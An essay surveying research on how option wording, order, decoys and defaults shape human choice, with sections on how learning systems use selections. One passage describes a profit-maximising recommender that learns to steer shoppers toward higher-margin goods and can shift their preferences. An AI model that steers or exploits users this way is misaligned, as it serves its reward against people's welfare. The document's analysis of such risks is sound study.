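# How the Presentation of Options Shapes Human Choice, and How Learning Systems Can Exploit It

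## Choices, choice sets and systems that learn from them

The order, wording or number of options can affect which one a person selects, even when each option stays the same. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects since the 1950s, and governments and firms have used them in pension forms, checkout pages and search results. Since the 1990s, software has taken over much of the work of arranging options. It records what visitors select and adjusts what it shows next. Such software can find patterns in human choice that no designer had in mind, and over time it may change what people want.

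A visitor to an online shop searches for a kettle and sees six. These six are the *choice set*, the options a person can see and select from at one moment. Under one kettle, the shop prints "95% of buyers kept it", though "5% of buyers sent it back" would be equally true. Each wording is a *frame*, one way of describing the same fact. A pre-ticked box adds a two-year warranty to the order, so the warranty is the *default*, the option a person gets by doing nothing. *Choice architecture* is the whole arrangement, including which kettles appear, their order, how they are described and which boxes are already ticked.

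Now suppose the page reorders itself after every click. The software behind it is a *learning system*, which uses past selections to decide which options to show next and how to show them. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed, such as the search term and the visitor's earlier clicks, into its next action, here an ordering of kettles. Its *reward* is the number that training maximises. The shop might set the reward to 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale, or to the profit on each sale, and the two can lead to quite different pages. Neither reward depends on whether the buyer is happy with the kettle a month later.

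### Selections as evidence of preference

The usual argument for learning from people's choices comes from economics. On the standard account, a person has stable preferences, ranks the available options by them and chooses the highest. An observer who sees enough choices can infer the ranking, which is why economists speak of *revealed preference*. That inference still needs an argument. The economic theorists Rubinstein and Salant describe "mental preferences" as attitudes toward objects, which a person can hold even about options that never come up for choice.

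Real selections vary from person to person and day to day, so the working models deal in probabilities. The best known is the logit model:

P(i) = exp(v_i) / Σ_j exp(v_j)

P(i) is the probability that a person selects option i, v_i is the value of that option, and exp(v_i) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power v_i. Σ_j means the sum of exp(v_j) over every option j in the choice set, including i. If a steel kettle has value 1 and a glass one has value 0, the probability of choosing the steel kettle is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. Only differences between values matter, so adding 10 to both values doesn't change the probabilities.

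According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a background paper to that year's economics prize, the psychologists who first built such models took individual choice to be inherently probabilistic. McFadden instead treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. A person's utility from option i is v_i plus a term for the part of that person's tastes that the analyst cannot observe. If these unobserved terms are independent across options and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the logit formula gives exactly the share of the population that chooses each option. Models of this family are called *random utility* models.

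McFadden tried the method on BART, the railway then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team's model, built on a survey of individual travellers, predicted 6.3%, and in 1975 the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden concedes in ACCESS Magazine that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once the trains ran. A forecast can match the total and still be wrong about how people behave, and the same caution applies when a firm defends a system by how well it predicts clicks.

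### Two properties and a red bus

Dividing P(i) by P(j) cancels the sums and leaves exp(v_i − v_j), so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If a plastic kettle of value 0 is added to the pair above, the shares become 58% for steel and 21% each for glass and plastic, and steel is still 2.72 times as popular as glass. The property is convenient because an analyst can compare two options using only the people who chose one or the other.

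*Regularity* is a weaker condition, requiring only that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one. The logit model satisfies it because a new option adds a positive amount to the denominator of each existing option's share. Any model in which each person has a fixed ranking also satisfies it. Someone who picks the steel kettle from three would also pick it from any two that include it, so adding the third can't raise steel's share.

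The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 where the stronger property fails. Blavatskyy (2024) notes in *Debreu's choice model* that the original example used a Debussy quartet and one Beethoven symphony under two conductors. In the version that is now standard, half of all travellers take a car and half take a blue bus. The operator then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
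|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 50% | 50% | none |
| Logit prediction after | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| What one would expect after | 50% | 25% | 25% |

*Nested logit models*, a set of lecture slides by Bierlaire, gives the car, the blue bus and the red bus the same travel time and hence the same value, so the formula predicts a one-third share for each. Because the formula keeps the ratio of car to blue bus at one to one, adding a red bus that differs only in colour lowers the predicted share of people who drive. This error comes from assuming that unrecorded tastes are independent across options, when someone with an unrecorded liking for the blue bus has the same liking for the red one. A shop that lists one kettle twice, in two near-identical entries, would get the same kind of bad forecast.

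Economists have addressed this problem with nested logit models, which group similar options together, and mixed logit models, which average over subpopulations with different tastes. The prize paper reports a proof that mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. But these models can't fit every observed pattern of choice. The expected bus shares violate independence but not regularity, since no existing option gains share when the new one is added. Laboratory experiments with decoys, options added to make another look better, have produced violations of regularity as well, and no mixture of fixed rankings can reproduce those. To fit them, the value v_i must depend on which other options are offered with option i.

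### Preferences made while choosing

Herbert Simon questioned the fixed ranking in the 1950s, before the logit model's success. He argued that people have too little time, information and computing power to rank everything, which he called bounded rationality. Instead, they search until they find something good enough. If the visitor to the kettle shop reads from the top of the list and buys the first acceptable kettle, the sale is evidence that the kettle was acceptable and came early. Reversing the list could lead the same visitor to buy a different kettle, even though their tastes hadn't changed.

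*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, who first chose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. Students who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

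An interview with one student, transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic, shows how persistent a preference reversal can be. Bet A gave 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. The average payoffs are nearly equal, about 385 and 386 points. The student chose B on all three occasions, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and only 400 each time for B. The proposed explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount to win and adjust downward, while a straight choice offers no such starting point. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons, so students' inexperience with betting cannot fully explain them.

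If the student were willing to buy and sell at the prices he bid, a trader could sell him A for 550, swap it for B, which he prefers, and buy B back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer and hold nothing. In the same magazine article, McFadden accepts that such trades happen in some very active markets but thinks they are far from universal, because people learn protective rules and grow suspicious of their own perceptions. That seems right for tricks people meet repeatedly and can recognise, but it is less reassuring when a page's arrangement changes between visits and visitors never see the alternative.

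Slovic, in *The construction of preference*, concluded that preferences are often "constructed--not merely revealed" when somebody asks for them. Methods of asking that are equivalent in theory can produce different orderings of the same options. A constructed preference is not necessarily bad or false. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. All of them wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature before answering. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small, the purchase was imaginary, and any written preference counted, however briefly it lasted. Still, most shoppers will recognise the experience of learning what they want from what the shop shows them.

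### What a machine takes from a selection

When people construct their preferences as they choose, a system's own page influences the selections it treats as evidence of what they want. The same holds for ratings. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high predicted scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100.

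If this error were random, it would average out over many raters, but some of it does not. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would behave better.

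Asking people about their interests does not settle what they prefer either. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with what they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, but the figure was still 62% when the declared lists were shuffled between readers. Declared interests are therefore somewhat informative about what people click, but leave much of it unexplained. The two can differ because clicks depend on which articles appeared, and what readers declare depends on what comes to mind when they fill in a form.

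The difficulty grows because the process is a loop in which the policy picks a choice set and an arrangement, a person selects, the selection becomes training data, and the updated policy picks the next page. Suppose two kettles have equal value and the top position adds 0.69 to v. Since exp(0.69) is about 2, the top kettle gets two thirds of the sales. A system that attributes sales to the kettle alone will estimate that the top kettle is twice as popular as the other and keep it on top, where it continues to sell more. As long as the kettles' positions stay fixed, only the sum of value and position effect can be estimated from the logs. Swapping the kettles at random would make it possible to estimate the two separately.

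So far this is only a mistake. But suppose the reward is profit, every visitor buys one kettle, and the shop earns £12 on the first kettle and £5 on the second. The average profit is £9.67 with the first on top and £7.33 with the second on top. A system that tries both orders and keeps the more profitable one will *steer* visitors to the first kettle, and it needs no concept of position or human weakness to do this. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) describes a shopkeeper with much the same aim, who wants visitors with larger budgets to choose goods with higher margins. *Steering* is a neutral word for influencing selections toward a target. It becomes *exploitation* when it uses a regularity in how people choose to serve the system's objective and leaves the person worse off, as it would if the first kettle cost more but were no better.

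A system can steer choices more strongly by adjusting after each one. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, simulated a learner that chose between two buttons 100 times. The aim was to draw it to the first button by scheduling 25 rewards on each. A rule of thumb (early rewards on the first button, late ones on the second) drew 55% of choices to the first button. A schedule optimised in advance for that type of learner drew 64%, and one that responded to each past choice drew 70%. When the designer assumed the wrong type of learner, the responsive schedule drew 52%, barely better than chance. These learners were simulated, but anyone who wants to steer choices is limited by how accurately they can model the chooser.

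### Selection, preference and welfare

An arrangement can have three kinds of effect. The smallest is a *changed selection*, where the visitor buys the top kettle but would have bought the other had it been on top. A *changed preference*, or preference shift, is a change over time in what the person wants. It should last after the visitor leaves the page, as when a visitor reads about temperature control and from then on looks for it in every kettle. A *change in welfare* leaves the person better or worse off in money, health, time or satisfaction.

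On the standard account, it is hard to distinguish between changing what people select, changing what they prefer and making them worse off, because selections reveal preferences and satisfying preferences makes people better off. If preferences are partly constructed, any of the three can occur without the others. A visitor who overlooks a pre-ticked warranty box loses money, but their preferences stay the same. A buyer whom the page steered to the more expensive kettle may find that it lasts twice as long. The kind of learning system also matters, because one that maximises reward over many steps can increase its reward by changing preferences as well as selections.

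Each outcome also needs its own measurement. Randomly varying the layout is enough to detect a change in what people select, but detecting a shift in their preferences requires asking or observing the same people later, under a different arrangement. Measuring welfare requires evidence from outside the log of selections, and common practice is weakest here. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says that the dominant measures of recommender systems, which pick and rank items for each user, treat behaviour as the "ground truth for user satisfaction". *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues, however, that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

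Some recent mathematical models assume that people's choices can differ from their true preferences. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) gives each user separate tables of true and revealed preferences, and defines an "engagement learner" whose payoff is the sum of only the revealed ratings. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user decides rationally whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines for how long. The system's payoff is the time spent, and the user's benefit need not rise with it.

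Regulators have also had to judge welfare from clicks. When Google changed how it displayed search results and traffic moved away from its competitors, the US Federal Trade Commission asked whether users had gained. *Estimating Demand*, a chapter on the economics of such questions, recounts that staff economists concluded from click-through data that they had. This and other evidence led the commission to close its "search bias" investigation by five votes to none. The conclusion may well have been correct, but results moved to a better position would get more clicks even if users were no better off. The inference therefore depends on how well the analysis separated the value of a result from the effect of its position.

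## Laboratory findings on wording, order and added options, from the 1950s

In a laboratory, an experimenter can keep the options the same, change one thing about how they are presented, and randomly assign people to the different versions. Dozens of teams have replicated some of the effects psychologists found this way, but other effects shrank or disappeared when the options were not just numbers on a page.

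### Wording

In the best-known experiment on framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it is the same programme as A. The same pattern appeared among university faculty and physicians.

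The explanation comes from *prospect theory*, Tversky and Kahneman's account of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording helps to set. They tend to compare the outcome with 600 deaths when they read "saved", and with no deaths when they read "die". The *value function* v turns each gain or loss into a subjective value. It flattens out in both directions, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. The square root can stand in for v, with a minus sign for losses. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3, or 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. In the other wording, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

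Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, but this does not produce the reversal, because doubling both of the negative numbers still leaves the gamble ahead. The theory also replaces probabilities with *decision weights*, which do contribute to the reversal. They understate moderate and high probabilities, which makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss more repellent.

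Framing can lead people to choose an option that is worse whatever happens. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions together. In the first, 84% chose a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73% who chose both the sure gain and the risky loss ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

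Splitting a lottery into stages also changes what people choose. In one version, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where they could have either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to decide before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. When the same choice was presented as a single round, with a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money.

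McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky applied framing to medicine in 1982, in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*. Patients, physicians and business students chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. Others read that 10 die during surgery, 32 die within a year and 66 die within five years. Radiation carried no risk of death during treatment but had worse five-year survival. In Tversky and Kahneman's later summary, 18% favoured radiation under the survival wording and 44% under the mortality wording, and the wording affected physicians as much as patients. Some later accounts overstate the result. Frey and Ethayarajh cite it as showing that patients are far more likely to consent to treatment when given survival rates, but the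 choices were hypothetical and every respondent picked one of the two treatments.

Framing has replicated well, though the effect is smaller. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. The two wordings differed by about 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.6), roughly half the original figure. The dispute now is mostly about what the effect means. David Mandel has argued that "200 people will be saved" can be read as "at least 200", which would make programme A better than programme C. In his experiments (2014), the reversal disappeared once the text specified exactly 200. This ambiguity probably explains part of the disease result, but it is a much less plausible explanation for McNeil's results, because those tables gave the number alive or dead at each stage out of 100.

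### Decoys and compromises

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Adding dominated goods should not affect the choices of a shopper who never buys them. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested this on 153 business students with choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each with two attributes. Every problem had a *target* and a *competitor*, neither of which dominated the other. Some students also saw a decoy that the target dominated and the competitor did not.

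Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, yet adding one raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average. The share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons between groups. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without decoys, the difference was only 3 points. Huber and colleagues attributed this smaller difference to people repeating their earlier answers.

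Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, ran a larger version with 372 students. In its beer example, the cheaper beer dominates the $2.20 decoy, which costs more and is no better. The more expensive beer dominates the $3.10 decoy in the same way.

| Beer | Six-pack price | Quality rating | Share with no decoy | Share with $2.20 decoy | Share with $3.10 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | $1.90 | 65 | 31% | 43% | 19% |
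| Dearer | $2.80 | 75 | 69% | 55% | 77% |
| Decoy | $2.20 or $3.10 | 65 or 75 | none | 2% | 4% |

Adding a third beer, the $2.20 decoy, raises the $1.90 beer's share of choices by 12 points. This violates regularity, the principle that a new option cannot increase the share of an existing one. A seller who earns more from the pricier beer would add the $3.10 decoy instead.

Researchers still disagree about why decoys work. Huber and colleagues considered a range explanation. If the target is weak on quality, a decoy of even lower quality widens the range of quality among the options and makes the target's shortfall look smaller. Decoys of this type did best, adding 13 points. But a decoy that stretched the range twice as far did no better than a moderate one, which the range explanation does not predict. Decoys that introduced another price level within the existing range added only 4 points.

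Simonson proposed that people who can't decide look for reasons. Whether price matters more than quality is a matter of taste, but anyone can see that the $1.90 beer is better than the $2.20 one, so the chooser can give that as a reason. He told half the students that the class would evaluate their decisions and might ask for justification. The decoy effect was stronger in that group. When the more expensive beer dominated the decoy, 87% of these students chose it, against 67% of those promised confidentiality. The search for reasons can't fully explain the effect, since Latty and Beekman (2011) reported a similar one in slime moulds.

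The same idea led Simonson to predict the *compromise effect*, in which people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. Across five product categories, options had shares 17.5 points higher on average when they were in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. Many of the comparisons set one three-option list against another, so they do not test regularity directly. The comparison using flats is cleaner because the available options stayed the same. Students chose between a flat 11 miles away in good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition, and half chose the nearer one. When others also read about a third flat, which was 1 mile away, in worse condition than either and no longer available, 66% chose the 6-mile flat.

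Having to justify the choice changed the compromise effect by only 2.6 points in this study, although it had made a larger difference in a pilot. People can defend a middle option as a balance but can also criticize it as best at nothing, so the prediction that justification would strengthen the effect was less firm than it was for decoys. Skeptics have tested the compromise effect less than the decoy effect, and there is no comparable number of failed attempts to reproduce it.

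### Pictures, real goods and a retraction

For thirty years, most decoy experiments gave every attribute as a number, as in the beer table. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested whether the effect survives when people can see or taste what they are choosing. They ran 19 experiments, each with 68 to 681 participants, using options such as drinks, sweets, fruit, films and hotel rooms. No decoy significantly raised its target's share. In one experiment, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a watered-down grape cut the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance, but it points toward a *repulsion effect*, in which a bad option makes a similar one less appealing.

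The more telling experiments kept the options constant and changed only their format. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with or without a decoy offering a 28% chance of $30. The decoy raised the riskier gamble's share from 21% to 37% when the probabilities were numbers, but only from 34% to 35% when they were shaded areas on a wheel. In a choice between televisions, the decoy raised the share of the option it was meant to favor from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a score, and lowered it from 53% to 35% when quality was shown in photographs of the screen image. Across all 38 studies, the effect appeared in four of the five fully numerical cases and in none of the 27 where people experienced or saw at least one attribute directly. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce a well-known demonstration from Dan Ariely's book *Predictably Irrational*,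 in which a decoy had raised the favored option's share in an MBA class from 32% to 84%.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar conclusion from 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 attempts produced a reliable effect, fewer than the studies' statistical power would predict if the effect were general. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both weakened it.

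The original researchers replied in the same year, Huber, Payne and Puto in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* and Simonson in *Vices and Virtues of Misguided Replications*. They mainly argued that a decoy can work only if people notice that the target dominates it and don't already have a strong preference. Some of Frederick's materials are open to this objection. The decoy for a $3.95 Tropicana orange juice was a supermarket's own brand at $3.75. It was cheaper, so it wasn't strictly dominated, and 13% of people chose it. But the objection doesn't apply to the gambles, where almost nobody chose the decoy in either format, so people evidently saw that it was inferior but weren't swayed by it.

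Decoys can sometimes work in visual displays. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), from a French research group, reports good evidence for the effect in two experiments where the options were points on a scatterplot, while a third was inconclusive. Though visual, a scatterplot lays out two quantities for comparison. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* also describes the decoy effect as fairly robust but dependent on the stimulus and the task. The effect seems to depend on whether the display makes it easy to compare options one attribute at a time.

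In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for decoy effects in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain, where shoppers had many more than three options. They inferred which wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same store that day, and measured quality by ratings on the wine app Vivino. They then compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better. Preference between the two shifted by roughly 1% when one of them dominated the average of the other wines on offer. Wines weren't randomly assigned to stores, so differences in local customers could account for some of this small shift. The study also measured preference between two wines, not each wine's share of all sales. Castillo makes a related distinction, noting that "the attraction effect" refers to two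 findings, only one of which violates regularity.

A much larger real-world effect turned out to be based on bad data. *The Decoy Effect as a Nudge* (Li, Sun and Chen, 2019) reported three experiments in food-processing factories, where workers were given a hand sanitiser spray either alone or next to a less convenient alternative, such as a squeeze bottle. Adding the alternative supposedly increased use of the spray by more than a standard deviation (d = 1.06). Frank Yu, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2018) checked the posted data in *In Press at Psychological Science*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada. The final digits of the sanitiser weights should have been spread about evenly, but in the first experiment 3s and 7s were oddly common. In the second, before any treatment began, average use in two separate rooms rose and fell together with a correlation of 0.94. When Yu and colleagues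 reshuffled the workers into random groups a million times, they got a correlation that high only 96 times.

Yu and colleagues did not identify who was responsible for the anomalies, and many people had handled the data between collection and publication. According to Retraction Watch, the researchers retracted the article because they could not explain the anomalies. APS, which publishes the journal, took down its own news story about the study in June 2019. The retraction removed what had looked like the best field evidence that decoys could be useful as nudges.

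### Order and number

An option's position affects how well people remember it, which can affect what they choose. In Bennet Murdock's free-recall experiments (1962), people who heard a list of words remembered the first few and the last several better than those in the middle. The advantage for early items is called *primacy*, and the advantage for late items is called *recency*. Which one appears in choices depends largely on whether people read or hear the options. Readers can stop early, as in Simon's account, and so favour options near the top, while listeners have the last options freshest in mind. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) set out this contrast for survey questions.

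Position can influence people's choices without their knowing it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of choices from left to right. None of the shoppers mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

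Elections provide the best test outside the laboratory because some American states rotate the order of names between districts. Miller and Krosnick (1998) examined 118 races in Ohio and found an order effect in about half of them, with candidates averaging 2.5 percentage points more when their names came first than when they came last. Ho and Imai (2008) studied California, which orders names on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet. In general elections, major-party candidates gained little or nothing from being first, but minor-party candidates did gain. In primaries, all types of candidates gained. Party labels may explain the difference, since voters who already know which party to support don't need a cue from the layout. The effect is small, but a few points can decide a close primary, and the evidence comes from real votes and random assignment.

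The effect of the number of options has been harder to establish. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passers-by and the smaller one 40%, but only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Of everyone who walked past, about 2% bought from the large display and 12% from the small. The proposed explanation, *choice overload*, is that comparing many options takes effort and raises the fear of choosing badly, so people put off the decision or enjoy its result less.

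A decade later Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants and found that the average effect of offering more options was almost exactly zero (d = 0.02). The results varied widely, with larger sets putting people off in some experiments and attracting them in others. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) tried to explain this variation using 99 observations from earlier work. They found overload more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is demanding, people are unsure what they like, or they intend to buy rather than just browse. These conditions are plausible and fit the wider pattern that presentation matters most to people without settled preferences. But the analysts identified them in existing studies, which is weaker evidence than predicting new results. The jam study does not support a general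 rule that shops should offer fewer options.

### Selections that change the chooser

Jack Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956) predates these experiments on how presentation affects choice, but it examined how a choice affects later preferences. Women rated eight household articles, such as a toaster and a coffee maker, and then chose one of two to keep. When they rated the articles again, they scored the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially if their first ratings of the two had been close. Brehm explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*. On this account, giving up something attractive is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that it was less attractive than they had thought.

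The finding stood for half a century before Chen and Risen (*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, 2010) showed that the method would produce it even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are noisy. Suppose a woman rates the toaster and the coffee maker 6 each, but her stable liking is 6.5 for the toaster and 5.5 for the coffee maker. She will probably choose the toaster, and her second ratings will on average be 6.5 and 5.5. The gap grows from 0 to 1 because the first ratings missed a preference that her choice revealed.

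Researchers can correct for the statistical artefact by having a control group rate the articles twice before choosing. The choice can't have affected those ratings, so any spread between chosen and rejected items in that group must be the artefact, and researchers subtract it. They can also avoid the artefact by making the choice uninformative. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations they could not see, then told them which one they had picked. Their ratings of the supposedly chosen destination still rose. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies with designs that avoid the artefact and found a moderate effect (d = 0.40). These later findings support Brehm's conclusion, although Chen and Risen's criticism invalidated his original proof.

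The dissonance explanation is in more doubt. In a replication of a different classic experiment by 39 laboratories, Vaidis and colleagues (2024) asked students to write essays against their own opinions. The students' attitudes moved toward the essays, but no further when they felt free to refuse, which should create dissonance. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, still give dissonance a role in their reading of the literature, but say that choices change preferences most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain, through learning and inference. For example, a person with no firm view of toasters may treat having picked one as evidence of liking it.

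In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials, and in no more than about a quarter when including those who reported suspicions later. Many of the rest gave reasons that applied only to the face they had been handed.

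The false feedback can also change later choices. When Johansson and colleagues (2014) showed people the same pairs again, those who had accepted a swapped face became more likely to choose it. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to a political questionnaire and asked them to explain the altered positions. The participants' attitudes moved toward the false answers, and the shift was still detectable a week later. In the one longer follow-up of ordinary choices, Sharot and colleagues (2012) found that choosing between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings of them two and a half to three years later. These studies are small, and the long-term result in particular needs repeating. Even so, they come closest in this literature to showing a preference shift, because the changes lasted beyond the presentation that caused them.

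Some of these effects are much better supported than others. Gain and loss framing has a robust effect, ballot order has a small but well-established effect where voters lack other cues, and making a choice appears to change how people later rate the options. Decoys work with tables of numbers but mostly fail with things people can see or taste. The compromise effect has good laboratory evidence behind it but has been tested less adversarially. A general choice overload effect is doubtful, and so is any claim that induced preferences last for years.

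## Defaults and nudges in public policy, from 2001

When governments took up behavioural research, they relied most on defaults. The best early evidence that defaults work came from company payrolls and national registers, where people's choices had real consequences.

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), a workplace pension account funded from wages and often topped up by employers. Before the change, employees had to sign up. Afterwards the company enrolled them unless they declined, and participation among new hires rose from 49% to 86%. By default, 3% of pay went into a cautious money market fund. Many people kept this rate and fund, although few earlier employees had chosen them. Inertia therefore increased the number of savers, but some probably saved less than they would have if they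 had filled in the form themselves.

Johnson and Goldstein (2003) found an even larger gap in organ donation. Some European countries register people as donors only if they ask (opt-in), while others presume consent unless a person objects (opt-out). Effective consent ranged from 4% to 28% in four opt-in countries and from 86% to almost 100% in seven opt-out countries. The Netherlands, then an opt-in country, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, without changing its rate. But "consent" means different things in the two groups, because in an opt-out country it includes everyone who has never thought about the matter.

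Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, turned such findings into a general programme in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture meant to alter behaviour without removing options or changing their costs much. Organ donation became the standard example of a powerful default, but Thaler and Sunstein did not recommend presumed consent. According to *Putting public policy defaults to the test*, they wanted to require people to choose whether to register, and speculated that this could produce as many registrations as presumed consent.

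The British government set up its Behavioural Insights Team, soon known as the nudge unit, in 2010. The US federal government formed a similar team in 2014, and other countries followed. These units mostly rewrite letters, emails and forms and test the new versions in randomised trials, which is cheap and rarely requires a new law. Pension defaults, by contrast, required legislation. According to NBC San Diego, they became central to American policy with the Pension Protection Act of 2006. Six other countries, including Britain, Italy and New Zealand, have since introduced automatic enrolment nationally.

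### Why people keep the default

Keeping the default takes no effort, while leaving it may mean finding a form, reading about funds or thinking about one's own death. But effort can't fully explain why people keep defaults. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. Changing the preselected answer took one click, yet 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default and only 42% when not donating was the default. When there was no default and people had to answer, 79% agreed.

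People may also take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees saw the preselected fund as a recommendation from the company. This *implied endorsement* depends on trusting whoever set the default, so a lack of trust may be one reason some opt-out defaults reduce the number of people who take the preselected option.

The default can also serve as the reference point from which people count gains and losses. Suppose a worker values $100 of extra take-home pay exactly as much as $100 of employer contributions, and losses weigh twice as much as gains. If the worker is already enrolled, leaving the plan means gaining $100 of pay but losing $100 of contributions, which feels like losing $200, so the worker stays. If the worker is not enrolled, joining means gaining the contributions but losing the pay, and the loss again counts double, so the same worker stays out. Psychologists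 call this *endowment*, because people treat the default as something they already own.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets that compared opt-out with opt-in. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, an opt-out default raised the share choosing the preselected option by an average of 27 percentage points. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were inconclusive and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects when they conveyed an endorsement or seemed to reflect the status quo. Differences in how much easier the default was to choose explained little of the variation, perhaps because nearly every default saves some effort. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covered a broader set of interventions, found the largest effects where designers changed how much effort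 an action took.

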